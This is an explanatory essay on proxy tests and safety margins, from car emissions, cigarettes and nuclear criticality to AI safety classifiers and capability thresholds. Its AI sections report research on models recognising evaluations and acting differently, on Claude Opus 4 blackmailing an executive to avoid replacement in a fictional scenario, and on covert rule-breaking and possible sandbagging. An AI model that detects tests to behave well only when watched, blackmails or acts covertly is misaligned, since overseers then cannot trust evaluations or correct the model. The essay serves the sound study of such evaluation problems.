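Regulators can address this problem by lowering the assumed share of electric driving to match the meters. A tougher laboratory cycle would not solve it, because no cycle can determine how often people plug in. The EU first lowered the share in 2025 and planned to lower it again in November 2026. The Commission has since proposed delaying the second reduction until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*. The Commission argues that manufacturers need short-term flexibility to invest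 in longer-range hybrids. *Émissions de CO2* (2026) dates the proposal to 28 November and quotes the Commission acknowledging that the official values do not match its road data. Member states and the European Parliament can still object.

### Cigarettes and the smoking machine

Smokers undermined a proxy test more thoroughly than drivers did, mostly without knowing it. From the late 1960s, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supported a standard machine method for rating cigarettes. The machine took a two-second, 35 ml puff every minute until the cigarette burnt down to a set length. A filter pad caught the tar and nicotine, and manufacturers advertised the measured amounts. Brands with low yields became known as "light".

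Manufacturers lowered the yields partly by punching rings of tiny holes in the filter. On each puff, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke. If 80% of a 35 ml puff is air from the holes, only 7 ml comes through the burning tobacco. The machine held the cigarette by its end and left the holes open, while smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers. With every hole blocked, the same puff would draw about five times as much smoke.

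Smokers also took larger and more frequent puffs. Most are addicted to nicotine and adjust their smoking until they get their usual dose, which researchers call compensation. *Nicotine yield from machine-smoked cigarettes and nicotine intakes in smokers* (Jarvis, Boreham and colleagues, 2001) estimated how much nicotine about 2,000 English smokers took in per cigarette by measuring a by-product of nicotine in their saliva.

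| Brands | Average machine yield of nicotine | Estimated intake per cigarette | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-yield group | 0.14 mg | 1.17 mg | about 8 |
| Highest-yield group | 0.91 mg | 1.31 mg | about 1.4 |

The strongest brands delivered more than six times as much nicotine as the weakest when measured by machine, but the difference in smokers was about 12%. No single multiplier could correct the machine ratings, because the error was greatest for the brands rated lowest in nicotine. A smoker who switched to a light brand to reduce the danger would have gained very little.

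Death records support this. Harris, Thun and colleagues (2004), in *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer*, followed more than 900,000 American adults for six years. Men who smoked low-tar or very-low-tar filter cigarettes died of lung cancer about as often as men who smoked medium-tar ones. Only smokers of unfiltered high-tar cigarettes had a clearly higher risk, by about 44%. Tar ratings therefore predicted differences in risk only at the extremes, not among the brands most smokers were choosing from.

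The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008. It cited a scientific consensus that the machine results did not help smokers judge how much tar and nicotine they would receive, and it concluded that advertising based on them could mislead. The following year Congress banned descriptions such as "light" and "mild", effective in 2010. Manufacturers had adapted as well as users. In 2006 a federal judge found that American cigarette companies knew about compensation and still marketed light brands as less harmful.

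Canada added a more intense machine test for cigarettes, with 55 ml puffs every 30 seconds and the ventilation holes taped over. Taping removes the advantage the holes give in testing, but a machine with a fixed puffing routine still cannot imitate smokers who adjust their puffing to the cigarette. Measuring nicotine by-products in smokers avoids this problem, but only after they have been exposed.

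### Measuring whether an AI model recognises a test

AI developers can also optimise for a test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on a popular ranking site before releasing its Llama 4 models. If a developer tests 27 equally good models and publishes only the best score, random error will make that score about two standard deviations too high on average.

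Evaluation awareness is a different problem, in which a model judges, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect emissions tests, but a model can learn to detect tests without anyone programming it to. Some of the text that models learn from describes AI tests, and many tests contain oddly convenient clues or implausible companies, which can give them away.

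The simplest way to measure whether models can recognise a test is to ask them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to say which came from tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC (the ranking measure introduced with the heart-disease models) of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges. Both models and people found tests of agents easier to recognise than tests of chat. The result shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test.

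Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and count how often it mentions a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI found that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. These two results come from different sets of tests, so they do not show which model is more aware of being tested. But because the rate can rise during training, a rate measured on an early version of a model may be far too low for the version that the developer releases.

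Counting mentions of being tested misses any recognition that the model does not write down. Researchers therefore also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. To confirm that such a signal separates tests from real use, they need examples of real use, which do not exist for an unreleased model.

Frequent remarks about being tested in a model's output can leave testers unable to reach a verdict. Apollo Research examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026, and the output often included remarks that the model was probably in a test. Apollo found no striking new misbehaviour, but did not offer a formal assessment because it thought the results would provide little evidence either way without much more work.

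### Recognising a test and acting on it

Recognising a test matters for a safety threshold only if it changes behaviour. For example, a driving-test candidate knows that an examiner is in the car, but a careful driver would drive in much the same way alone.

Some of the evidence is correlational. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave models control of email at a fictional company, where a model would learn that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. But the runs were grouped by the model's own statements, so whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. A model might also call a scenario fictional partly to explain a decision it has already made.

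Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested provide stronger evidence. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, altered models' written reasoning about whether they were in a test and observed what the models then did. The models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, less often when they reasoned that they were in a test than when that reasoning was absent. The paper's main result is that special training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but part of that improvement may reflect better recognition of tests.

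Anthropic intervened more directly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This is evidence that recognising a test reduces misbehaviour, although the suppression may have affected more than test recognition.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained a model to write computer code in one style during tests and another in use. A similar intervention made the model use its deployment style even when the prompt indicated a test. The researchers already knew how the model would behave in use, which testers of an ordinary model do not. The method could still fail on a model that learned in some other way to act differently during tests.

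How much a test can understate misbehaviour depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose testers see misbehaviour in 1% of runs, and the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in 20% of runs, the misbehaviour rate in the other runs is 1.25%, which would seldom change a decision. If it recognises the test in 90% of runs, the rate in the others is 10%. Testers who count only the runs in which the model writes that it is being tested will correct for too little.

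### Why a safe test differs from deployment

Some AI safety researchers argue that making tests more realistic can never remove the problem completely. A test of whether a model would do serious harm must not allow serious harm, so testers who do not yet trust a model have to limit its power, for example by giving it a copy of a computer network instead of a real one. A deployed model needs some real power to be useful, and that power gives it some ability to cause damage. The most dangerous situations in deployment will therefore always differ from those in the test.

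If a model could detect this difference and was inclined to misuse real power, its good behaviour in tests would not assure testers that it would behave well in the situations that matter most. The model would not have to tell tests from real use correctly every time, but testers would need to be confident about its behaviour in every situation where it could do great damage.

Measuring evaluation awareness has the same problem. Researchers can build a mock test and a mock deployment and check whether a model distinguishes them, but both are safe tests. To apply the result to a real deployment, they have to assume that the model can't tell real deployment from a test more easily than it can tell the two mock settings apart.

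Car regulators could avoid this difficulty by measuring the harm directly on ordinary roads, because a test drive that releases a few extra grams of NOx does little damage. Testing an untrusted model by giving it control of a real power grid could do much more damage.

The argument proves that a difference exists, but not that a given model can detect it. Today's models have limited abilities, and testers can make detection harder by using realistic data, as OpenAI does when it replays past conversations to a new model. In ordinary chat, this may leave almost nothing to detect, because the input is a real user's message, the output is text, and a bad answer rarely causes a catastrophe.

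Realistic data helps less with agents that act over many steps. Once a new model does something the old one did not, the recorded conversation contains no response to it, so testers have to invent one. Records from an older model also lack the tasks that people will give only to a more capable one. Those tasks may include the rare, high-powered actions that developers most need to test reliably.

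Testers can try to find out how realistic a test must be before a model stops recognizing it, by giving the model a series of tests that range from obvious to highly realistic and asking whether each one is a test. If the model identifies the obvious ones and then begins to guess, the tests beyond that point are probably realistic enough for that model. This works only if the model is trying to answer correctly, because one that hid its recognition would appear to reach its limit too early. Hiding it consistently across the series is presumably harder than spotting a single test, so the method can provide useful evidence about a model of modest ability, but much less about one that might understand the purpose of the series.

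## Choosing the cut-off and the margin

A test reading rarely equals the value in real operation, even when nobody adapts to the test. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore has to convert between the two and add a margin for error in the conversion. The calculation is short, but each number in it needs evidence.

### The arithmetic of a cut-off

Suppose the oven-glove factory puts sensors on the palms of restaurant cooks and compares their skin temperature with the readings from the silicone hand. The results lie close to a straight line:

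operational value = a + b × test reading

The slope b is the number of degrees by which a cook's skin warms for each extra degree on the dummy, and a is a constant offset. Predictions from the line will be wrong by varying amounts, and s is the standard deviation of those errors. L is the highest skin temperature the factory will accept in a restaurant. Finally, k is the number of standard deviations the factory wants to allow for. A design passes if its predicted temperature plus k·s is no higher than L, which gives

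cut-off = (L − a − k·s) / b

If a is 3 °C, b is 1.1, s is 2 °C, L is 50 °C and k is 2, the cut-off is (50 − 3 − 4) / 1.1, or 39.1 °C. Without the allowance for error it would be 42.7 °C, so the margin is 3.6 °C. A design that reads exactly 42.7 °C would have an even chance of exceeding 50 °C on a cook's hand. At 39.1 °C the chance is about 2%, provided the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

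In some tests, such as measuring the energy a steel bar absorbs before it breaks, a high reading is good. The slope is then negative, and the same formula gives a minimum reading instead of a maximum. The body-armour researchers skipped the conversion, although their data on clay and goats would have given a slope of 1/1.28.

The formula can also show that a test is useless for setting a limit. In the English study of smokers, the groups with the lowest and highest machine yields differed by 0.77 mg of nicotine in yield but by only 0.14 mg in intake. A line through those two points has a slope of about 0.18 and an offset of 1.14 mg. To keep intake below 1 mg per cigarette, a regulator would have to require a machine yield of about −0.8 mg, which is impossible.

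The margin has to cover both the scatter of individual designs around the line and the uncertainty about where the line runs. A common mistake is to use an s that measures only the uncertainty about the line. With enough data, the factory can know the average relationship very precisely and still predict a single new design badly.

The people setting the cut-off have to choose L and k themselves, L based on how much harm is acceptable and k on how often they accept being wrong. The formula also assumes that a, b and s will stay the same, but they may change if kitchen conditions change or designers adapt the glove to the test. A larger k gives some protection against small changes of this kind, but the original data don't show how large it should be.

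### Limits for fissile material

Nuclear engineers set out these deductions more explicitly than almost anyone else. People who store or process enriched uranium must prevent criticality accidents, in which a self-sustaining chain reaction gives off intense radiation. To do so, they control the multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in one generation of the reaction divided by the number in the previous generation. If this factor is below 1, the reaction dies out.

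Testing a storage rack by adding uranium until a reaction starts would be dangerous, so analysts calculate the factor with a computer code. They check the code against benchmark experiments, laboratory assemblies that experimenters adjusted until the reaction only just sustained itself. The true factor in each experiment is therefore almost exactly 1, and the code's error is the difference between its result and 1.

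The NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (2001) starts from 1 and subtracts an amount for each source of doubt. Suppose a code gives an average of 0.995 for the benchmarks:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Point at which the reaction sustains itself | 1.000 |
| Bias of the code | −0.005 |
| Uncertainty in the bias | −0.010 |
| Fixed margin | −0.050 |
| Highest permitted result | 0.935 |

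Many of these codes simulate the random paths of individual neutrons, so each result has its own statistical error. Under the guide, analysts add two standard errors to the result before comparing it with the limit. A rack with a calculated factor of 0.932 and a standard error of 0.002 counts as 0.936 and fails.

This is the glove formula with a slope of 1. The bias corrects a known error, and the uncertainty allows for the scatter and limited number of the benchmark results. The fixed margin covers errors that the benchmarks may not have revealed. The guide requires it to be at least 0.02 and calls for a technical justification. In one of its examples, a container may be half an inch out of shape, which would change the factor by 0.01. If staff would clearly notice a container that far out of shape, the guide considers a margin of 0.02 justified.

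The guide treats overestimates and underestimates differently. If a code overestimates the factor on average, the analyst sets the bias to zero instead of raising the limit. Operators lose some capacity, but they avoid relying on an error that might not recur in their own plant.

### How much the number of benchmarks matters

A small set of benchmarks may miss the cases in which the code performs worst. The guide therefore multiplies the scatter of the results by a factor that depends on the number of experiments: 2.911 for 10, 2.292 for 25 and 2.065 for 50. These factors give 95% confidence that at least 95% of comparable results lie above the calculated bound. With unlimited data, the factor would fall to 1.645.

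They apply only if the results follow a normal distribution. Otherwise, the analyst can use the lowest result as the bound, but needs at least 59 experiments for the same confidence. If more than 5% of all comparable results were below the bound, the chance that none of the 59 results would fall below it would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With 25 experiments the confidence is only 72%, and the guide deducts a further 0.02. The NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (2025) repeats the guide's further deductions, but notes that the original sources never documented the basis for them. The NRC believes they are conservative because they are large compared with the errors of modern codes.

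In an example from the 2001 guide with 25 experiments, the average bias is only −0.00017, but the allowance for uncertainty is 0.0242, more than 100 times as large. Subtracting a margin of 0.02 and a further 0.03 brings the limit to 0.92562.

An average bias near zero can be misleading, though. The experiments in this example differ in the ratio of hydrogen to uranium-235. At the lowest ratio, the code's answers are 0.004 to 0.013 too high, and at the highest ratio they are 0.012 to 0.014 too low. The errors nearly cancel in the average, but a plant that works only at the high ratio would still get answers that are too low. When the guide fits a line to the trend, the bound at the highest ratio falls from 0.976 to 0.952 before any margin is subtracted, a drop larger than the 0.02 margin itself. The guide therefore uses the single bound only for data without an apparent trend.

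### Margin for use outside the benchmarks

Benchmark experiments rarely match a plant exactly. The guide calls their calibration range the area of applicability. An analyst who goes beyond it must subtract an extra margin.

In one of the guide's examples, a plant handles a uranyl nitrate solution, but the only experiments used uranium oxyfluoride. The analyst can run the code for both solutions, changing nothing else, to see how much the result depends on the difference. The analyst then uses this comparison and engineering judgement to set the extra margin. An extra margin of 0.03 would lower the limit from 0.935 to 0.905.

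An extra margin can justify only limited extrapolation beyond the test data. According to the guide, going even 5% to 10% beyond the tested range of a parameter is a large step, and beyond 10% analysts should generally add new experiments. The NRC's 2025 report says that additional margin cannot compensate for a poorly characterised system or an inaccurate calculation.

The same report contains several rules that would suit other fields. Analysts should take benchmarks from independent series of experiments, because experiments that share equipment or materials may share errors. They may not discard a result merely because it makes the limit stricter. A validation applies only to the version of the code that was tested, so each new version must be validated again.

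### Earplugs and the halving rule

Criticality analysts use laboratory data to correct a calculation, but in hearing protection the laboratory result itself needs correcting for the workplace. In the United States, earplugs and earmuffs carry a Noise Reduction Rating in decibels, based on laboratory tests. According to the industry bulletin EARLog, specialists began in the late 1970s to measure the protection that workers actually received. Workers usually get less protection than the rating implies. They may push earplugs in too loosely, for example, or wear earmuffs over glasses.

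The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) responded with a 50% safety factor for laboratory ratings, described in a letter from its director of field operations (Miles, 1984). Users first subtract 7 dB from the rating, because it applies to a different way of weighting sound frequencies from the usual workplace measure, dBA. They then halve the result. ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, quotes OSHA as explaining that workers can "seldom" achieve the laboratory values.

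For an earplug with a rating of 29 in noise of 100 dBA, the uncorrected calculation gives 100 − (29 − 7), or 78 dBA at the ear. Halving the 22 dB of protection to 11 dB raises the result to 89 dBA, which is more than 12 times as much sound energy. According to OSHA's *Methods for Estimating the Adequacy of Hearing Protector Attenuation*, protectors must bring exposure down to 85 dB for workers whose hearing has already worsened significantly, so the earplug passes without the correction but fails with it. However, the halving is only a recommendation, and the mandatory methods include using the rating printed on the package.

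A single factor of 50% treats all products alike, but other US rules distinguish between types. Canadian Audiologist reports that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) re-examined the data and, in a 1998 scheme, kept 75% of the rating for earmuffs, 50% for formable plugs and 30% for other plugs. The railroad regulations, in their *Methods for Estimating the Adequacy of Hearing Protector Attenuation*, let employers subtract 7 dB from the rating and then reduce the remainder by 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on the type. The table shows the estimated level at the ear, in dBA, for a product rated 29 in noise of 100 dBA.

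| Method | Earmuffs | Formable plugs | Other plugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating without correction | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| OSHA halving | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Railroad rule | 82.4 | 86.8 | 91.2 |
| NIOSH 1998 | 85.3 | 92.5 | 98.3 |

The methods differ by as much as 9 dB, but both of the detailed ones rate earmuffs well above plugs. So the flat rule, though easy for a site manager to remember, probably underrates earmuffs and overrates some plugs.

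Halving corrects the typical bias but does not allow separately for differences between workers. Canadian Audiologist says that custom-moulded plugs can range from fully effective to useless, depending on the ear impression and the laboratory. Suppose the level at the ear varies between workers with a standard deviation of 5 dB, and an employer wants 95% of them to be below 85 dBA. In 100 dBA noise, the halving rule alone requires a rating of at least 37. Allowing for the variation raises this to about 53. An employer whose best plug is rated at 29 would have to make the machines quieter or add a second protector. *Calculating Hearing Protection Effectiveness* (2025), an insurer's guide, adds 5 dB for a second protector, which brings the estimate down to 84 dBA. That meets the limit for the typical worker but leaves only 1 dB for variation between workers.

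The National Academies' *Technology for a Quieter America* (2010) reported more than two decades of debate over the label, much of it about the difference between the printed ratings and the protection users received.

### Rare harms and false alarms

A safety classifier scores each request or answer for danger, and the developer chooses the score above which the system blocks it or sends it for review. Raising this cut-off reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through. Because harmful requests are rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct alarms.

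Suppose an AI service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. On the developer's test set, the classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. In real use, with the same cut-off, it detects 70% and raises false alarms on 0.3%.

| Per day | At the test-set rates | At the rates in use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 70 |
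| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 1 in 106 | 1 in 430 |

Even at the test-set rates, a reviewer would have to check more than 100 flagged requests to find a harmful one. If each check takes two minutes, the service needs about 42 eight-hour reviewer shifts a day. At the rates seen in real operation, it needs about 125 shifts, and six times as many harmful requests get through.

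These figures depend heavily on the base rate, the proportion of requests that are harmful. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, the classifier with 95% detection would catch 9,500 of them, and almost half of its alarms would be correct. A developer who knows the two error rates but not the base rate therefore can't tell how likely an alarm is to be correct. If only 100 requests were harmful, a classifier with 95% detection would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 105,000 for half of its alarms to be correct.

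Choosing a cut-off also requires deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind's Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) made this choice for a classifier that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate, then chose the cut-off with the lowest weighted total. They wanted the classifier to almost never flag ordinary users, but tolerated more false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

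Weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate can still favour catching attackers over sparing ordinary users, because the two rates have very different denominators. In the imaginary service, one more missed request raises the miss rate by a full percentage point, while one more false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by a hundred-thousandth of a point. Even with the ten-to-one weighting, a single miss would therefore count as much as 10,000 false alarms. A developer should work out how many false alarms would equal one miss in its own traffic before adopting anyone else's weights.

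### Why the cut-off shifts on real traffic

Developers often train and calibrate classifiers on synthetic examples written by another AI model, because real examples of dangerous requests are scarce and using customers' conversations raises privacy problems. The synthetic examples can differ from real traffic in two ways that matter for the cut-off.

What a score means depends partly on the base rate, the proportion of requests that are harmful. If half of the training examples are harmful, a score of 0.99 may mean odds of 99 to 1 that a request is harmful. In a service where one request in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of roughly 1 to 1,000. A developer who knows both proportions can correct for this with a formula.

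The scores may also shift, and no formula can correct for that without real data. Synthetic harmful requests may be more explicit than real ones, in which case the real ones receive lower scores. Synthetic harmless requests may leave out the pasted documents, slang and odd questions that real users send, some of which raise the score. A small rise in the scores of harmless requests can greatly increase false alarms because the cut-off lies far out among the highest of those scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a rise of a third of a standard deviation triples the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. Under the same assumption, the scores of harmful requests would have to fall by 1.1 standard deviations to reduce detection from 95% to 70%.

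The false-alarm rate also depends on who uses the service. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests and 6.71% of harmless security questions. With the same probe and cut-off, the overall false-alarm rate is about 0.76% if security questions make up 1% of a service's traffic, and 1.9% if they make up 20%, as they might at a company that sells security software.

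### What developers have measured

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes a request. Running it takes very little extra compute because the model produces that activity anyway. Kramár and colleagues set the cut-offs for their probes on short requests, then tested the probes on several kinds of material, including prompts full of computer code that averaged more than 900,000 tokens (word fragments).

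| Probe | False alarms: short | False alarms: long | Misses: short | Misses: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over the prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Selected design | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The first two probes perform similarly on short requests, but on long ones the first misses almost everything and the second raises 13 times as many false alarms. The first averages over the whole prompt, so its score depends on how much ordinary text surrounds the relevant part. The second takes a maximum, which is more likely to be high by accident when the prompt is longer. No single cut-off would suit both lengths for either probe. The selected design also takes the highest score among short stretches of text, but it weights the words within each stretch, and its error rates changed much less with length.

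These results come from test sets, and some of the long prompts were artificial. But the researchers set the cut-off using harmless requests unrelated to coding, then checked it using only coding requests. This made the test more informative than splitting one collection at random, which would have left the same gaps in both halves.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its first paper on the subject, reports figures from real traffic for classifiers trained on synthetic data generated from written rules. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That count is small enough that the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

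A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared expected and actual refusal rates. They set the cut-offs of several systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, a system with separate classifiers for requests and answers refused 0.073%. One that reads the request and answer together refused 0.038%. A third system, which adds a first stage that uses little compute, refused 0.036%, though the researchers had set the 0.1% cut-off on its second stage alone. Adding a first stage can only reduce the number of refusals.

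So the public conversations overestimated the refusal rate by up to a factor of about three. This error is good for users, who get fewer refusals than predicted. But if Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of real traffic, it could have used a lower cut-off and probably caught more harmful requests.

In a month-long shadow deployment on real traffic from December 2025, where the classifier scored requests without affecting the answers, the final system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Shadow deployment is a good way to set a cut-off because the developer can see how many people it would affect before anyone is refused. The system has two cut-offs. At the first, a probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which uses more computation and contributed to the final decision. Only about one in 110 of those exchanges would have been refused. The first cut-off can be loose because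 a false alarm there only uses some computing time, which users don't notice.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the first paper. This exaggerates the benefit of the new design, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Much of the drop must have come from other changes, possibly including the choice of cut-off. The two papers also use different units, since one counts conversations and the other counts queries, and a conversation can contain many queries.

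A refusal rate also differs from a false-alarm rate, since some refusals are correct. If harmful requests are as rare as in the imaginary service, the two rates are nearly equal. But a refusal rate doesn't measure misses. To estimate those, the developer would have to examine requests the classifier let through. With five misses among 10 million requests, reviewers would have to read about 2 million at random to find one.

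### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set a cut-off from the order of the scores, without assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution. Suppose a developer wants a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. The developer takes a random sample of 9,999 harmless requests from recent traffic, ranks their scores and places the cut-off at the tenth highest. A new harmless request is equally likely to take any of 10,000 places in the ranking. Ten of those places are above the cut-off, so the request has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm. The smallest sample that can support this guarantee is 999 requests, with the cut-off at the highest score.

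The same method works for misses. If the cut-off is the lowest score among 19 harmful requests, the next harmful request has a one in 20 chance of scoring below it, so the guaranteed miss rate is 5%.

This is an average over all the samples of 19 that the developer might have drawn, and the miss rate for the sample it did draw may be higher. The NRC's guide works out the same case for 19 criticality experiments and gives only 62.3% confidence that at least 95% of all results lie above the lowest one. A developer who wants 95% confidence that its cut-off misses at most 5% of harmful requests needs a sample of 59, just as a criticality analyst needs 59 experiments.

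The guarantee also applies to the traffic as a whole. A classifier could meet the 0.1% target and still flag 2% of nurses' questions, if nurses send few enough of the requests. To protect a particular group, the developer has to calibrate on a sample from that group.

This assumes that the new request comes from the same source as the sample, so that only chance determines its place in the ranking. Statisticians call this exchangeability. For harmless requests, the assumption is reasonable over a few days, and the developer can draw a new sample when the service gains new users or features. It is much less reasonable for harmful requests. People who want dangerous help may change how they ask once a classifier starts to refuse them, and a developer seldom has a random sample of their requests. If the developer calibrates on 59 requests written by its own staff, the guarantee covers only the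 next request that the staff write.

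## Biological and cyber capability thresholds for AI models

AI developers use capability thresholds to decide which models are most dangerous and should get their strictest safety classifiers. A capability threshold is usually a sentence about what people could do with a model, and somebody has to judge whether the test results show that it is true. The limits on clay, steel and fuel tubes, by contrast, are numbers that a technician can compare with a reading.

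### The wording and the tests

The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (2025). A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Developer | Biological (and chemical) weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons: significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Novel weapons: can take the place of the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need | No separate threshold |
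| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people | High: removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a large scale. Critical: finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
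| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Developers cannot directly test most of what these thresholds describe. Instead, they give models written questions and simulated tasks, and occasionally run trials in which people work with a model's help. They must then judge whether the results mean that a model has met the threshold as worded, and the frameworks provide few rules for doing so.

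Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave much of that judgement open. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The glove factory had to choose the highest skin temperature it would accept before it could calculate a cut-off. Most frameworks lack an equivalent figure.

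Uplift is an improvement over a baseline, so the choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI compares its biological High threshold with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A developer that compared each model with the one before could find a small increase every time, even if the total increase became very large. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, warn that such comparisons can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

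Some companies have tried numerical thresholds. According to Jackson and colleagues, OpenAI's first draft framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. The AI company Magic sets its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure.

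Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests and margins. Its first policy, in 2023, required a sixfold buffer in effective computation between the models it tested and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. It removed the requirement in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. In its current policy, Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

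This flexibility is useful because a fixed test may become outdated or miss a new danger. But the developer then chooses which evidence is decisive after seeing the results. Outsiders can check the reasoning but cannot predict the verdict, so it is hard for them to tell whether the developer's judgement is better or just more convenient.

### Ruling a capability out

To rule out a capability, a developer needs good evidence that the model falls clearly short of the threshold. Failing to rule out a capability is a weaker finding than showing that the model has it. A developer that applies the safeguards when it has only failed to rule the capability out is making a precautionary classification.

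Written questions are useful for ruling out a capability. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a beginner through it, provided the testers have drawn out the model's full ability and it has not underperformed because it recognised a test. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because building a weapon also takes materials, equipment, time and practical skill. Written questions therefore become less useful for ruling out a capability as models improve.

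Several classifications have been precautionary. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed the relevant weapons threshold. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Precaution is a relatively small burden when it means filters and security measures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to maintaining classifiers, access controls and security controls at both of its weapons thresholds. The classifiers will block some biologists' legitimate questions, but most users will notice little difference. At higher thresholds, the response may include delaying a model's training or release, which gives the developer a much stronger commercial reason to conclude that the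 model hasn't reached the threshold.

Because OpenAI sometimes applies the "High" label as a precaution, the label can mean either that the company has strong evidence of a capability or only that it could not rule one out. Two models with the same label may therefore differ greatly in ability, so readers need the evidence as well as the classification.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

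Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

This result makes it hard to rule out dangerous help on the grounds that the model lacks knowledge. However, specialists wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and may not notice if the model's answer is wrong.

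*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with biology tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model a process for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used AI.

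The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only nine people managed it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
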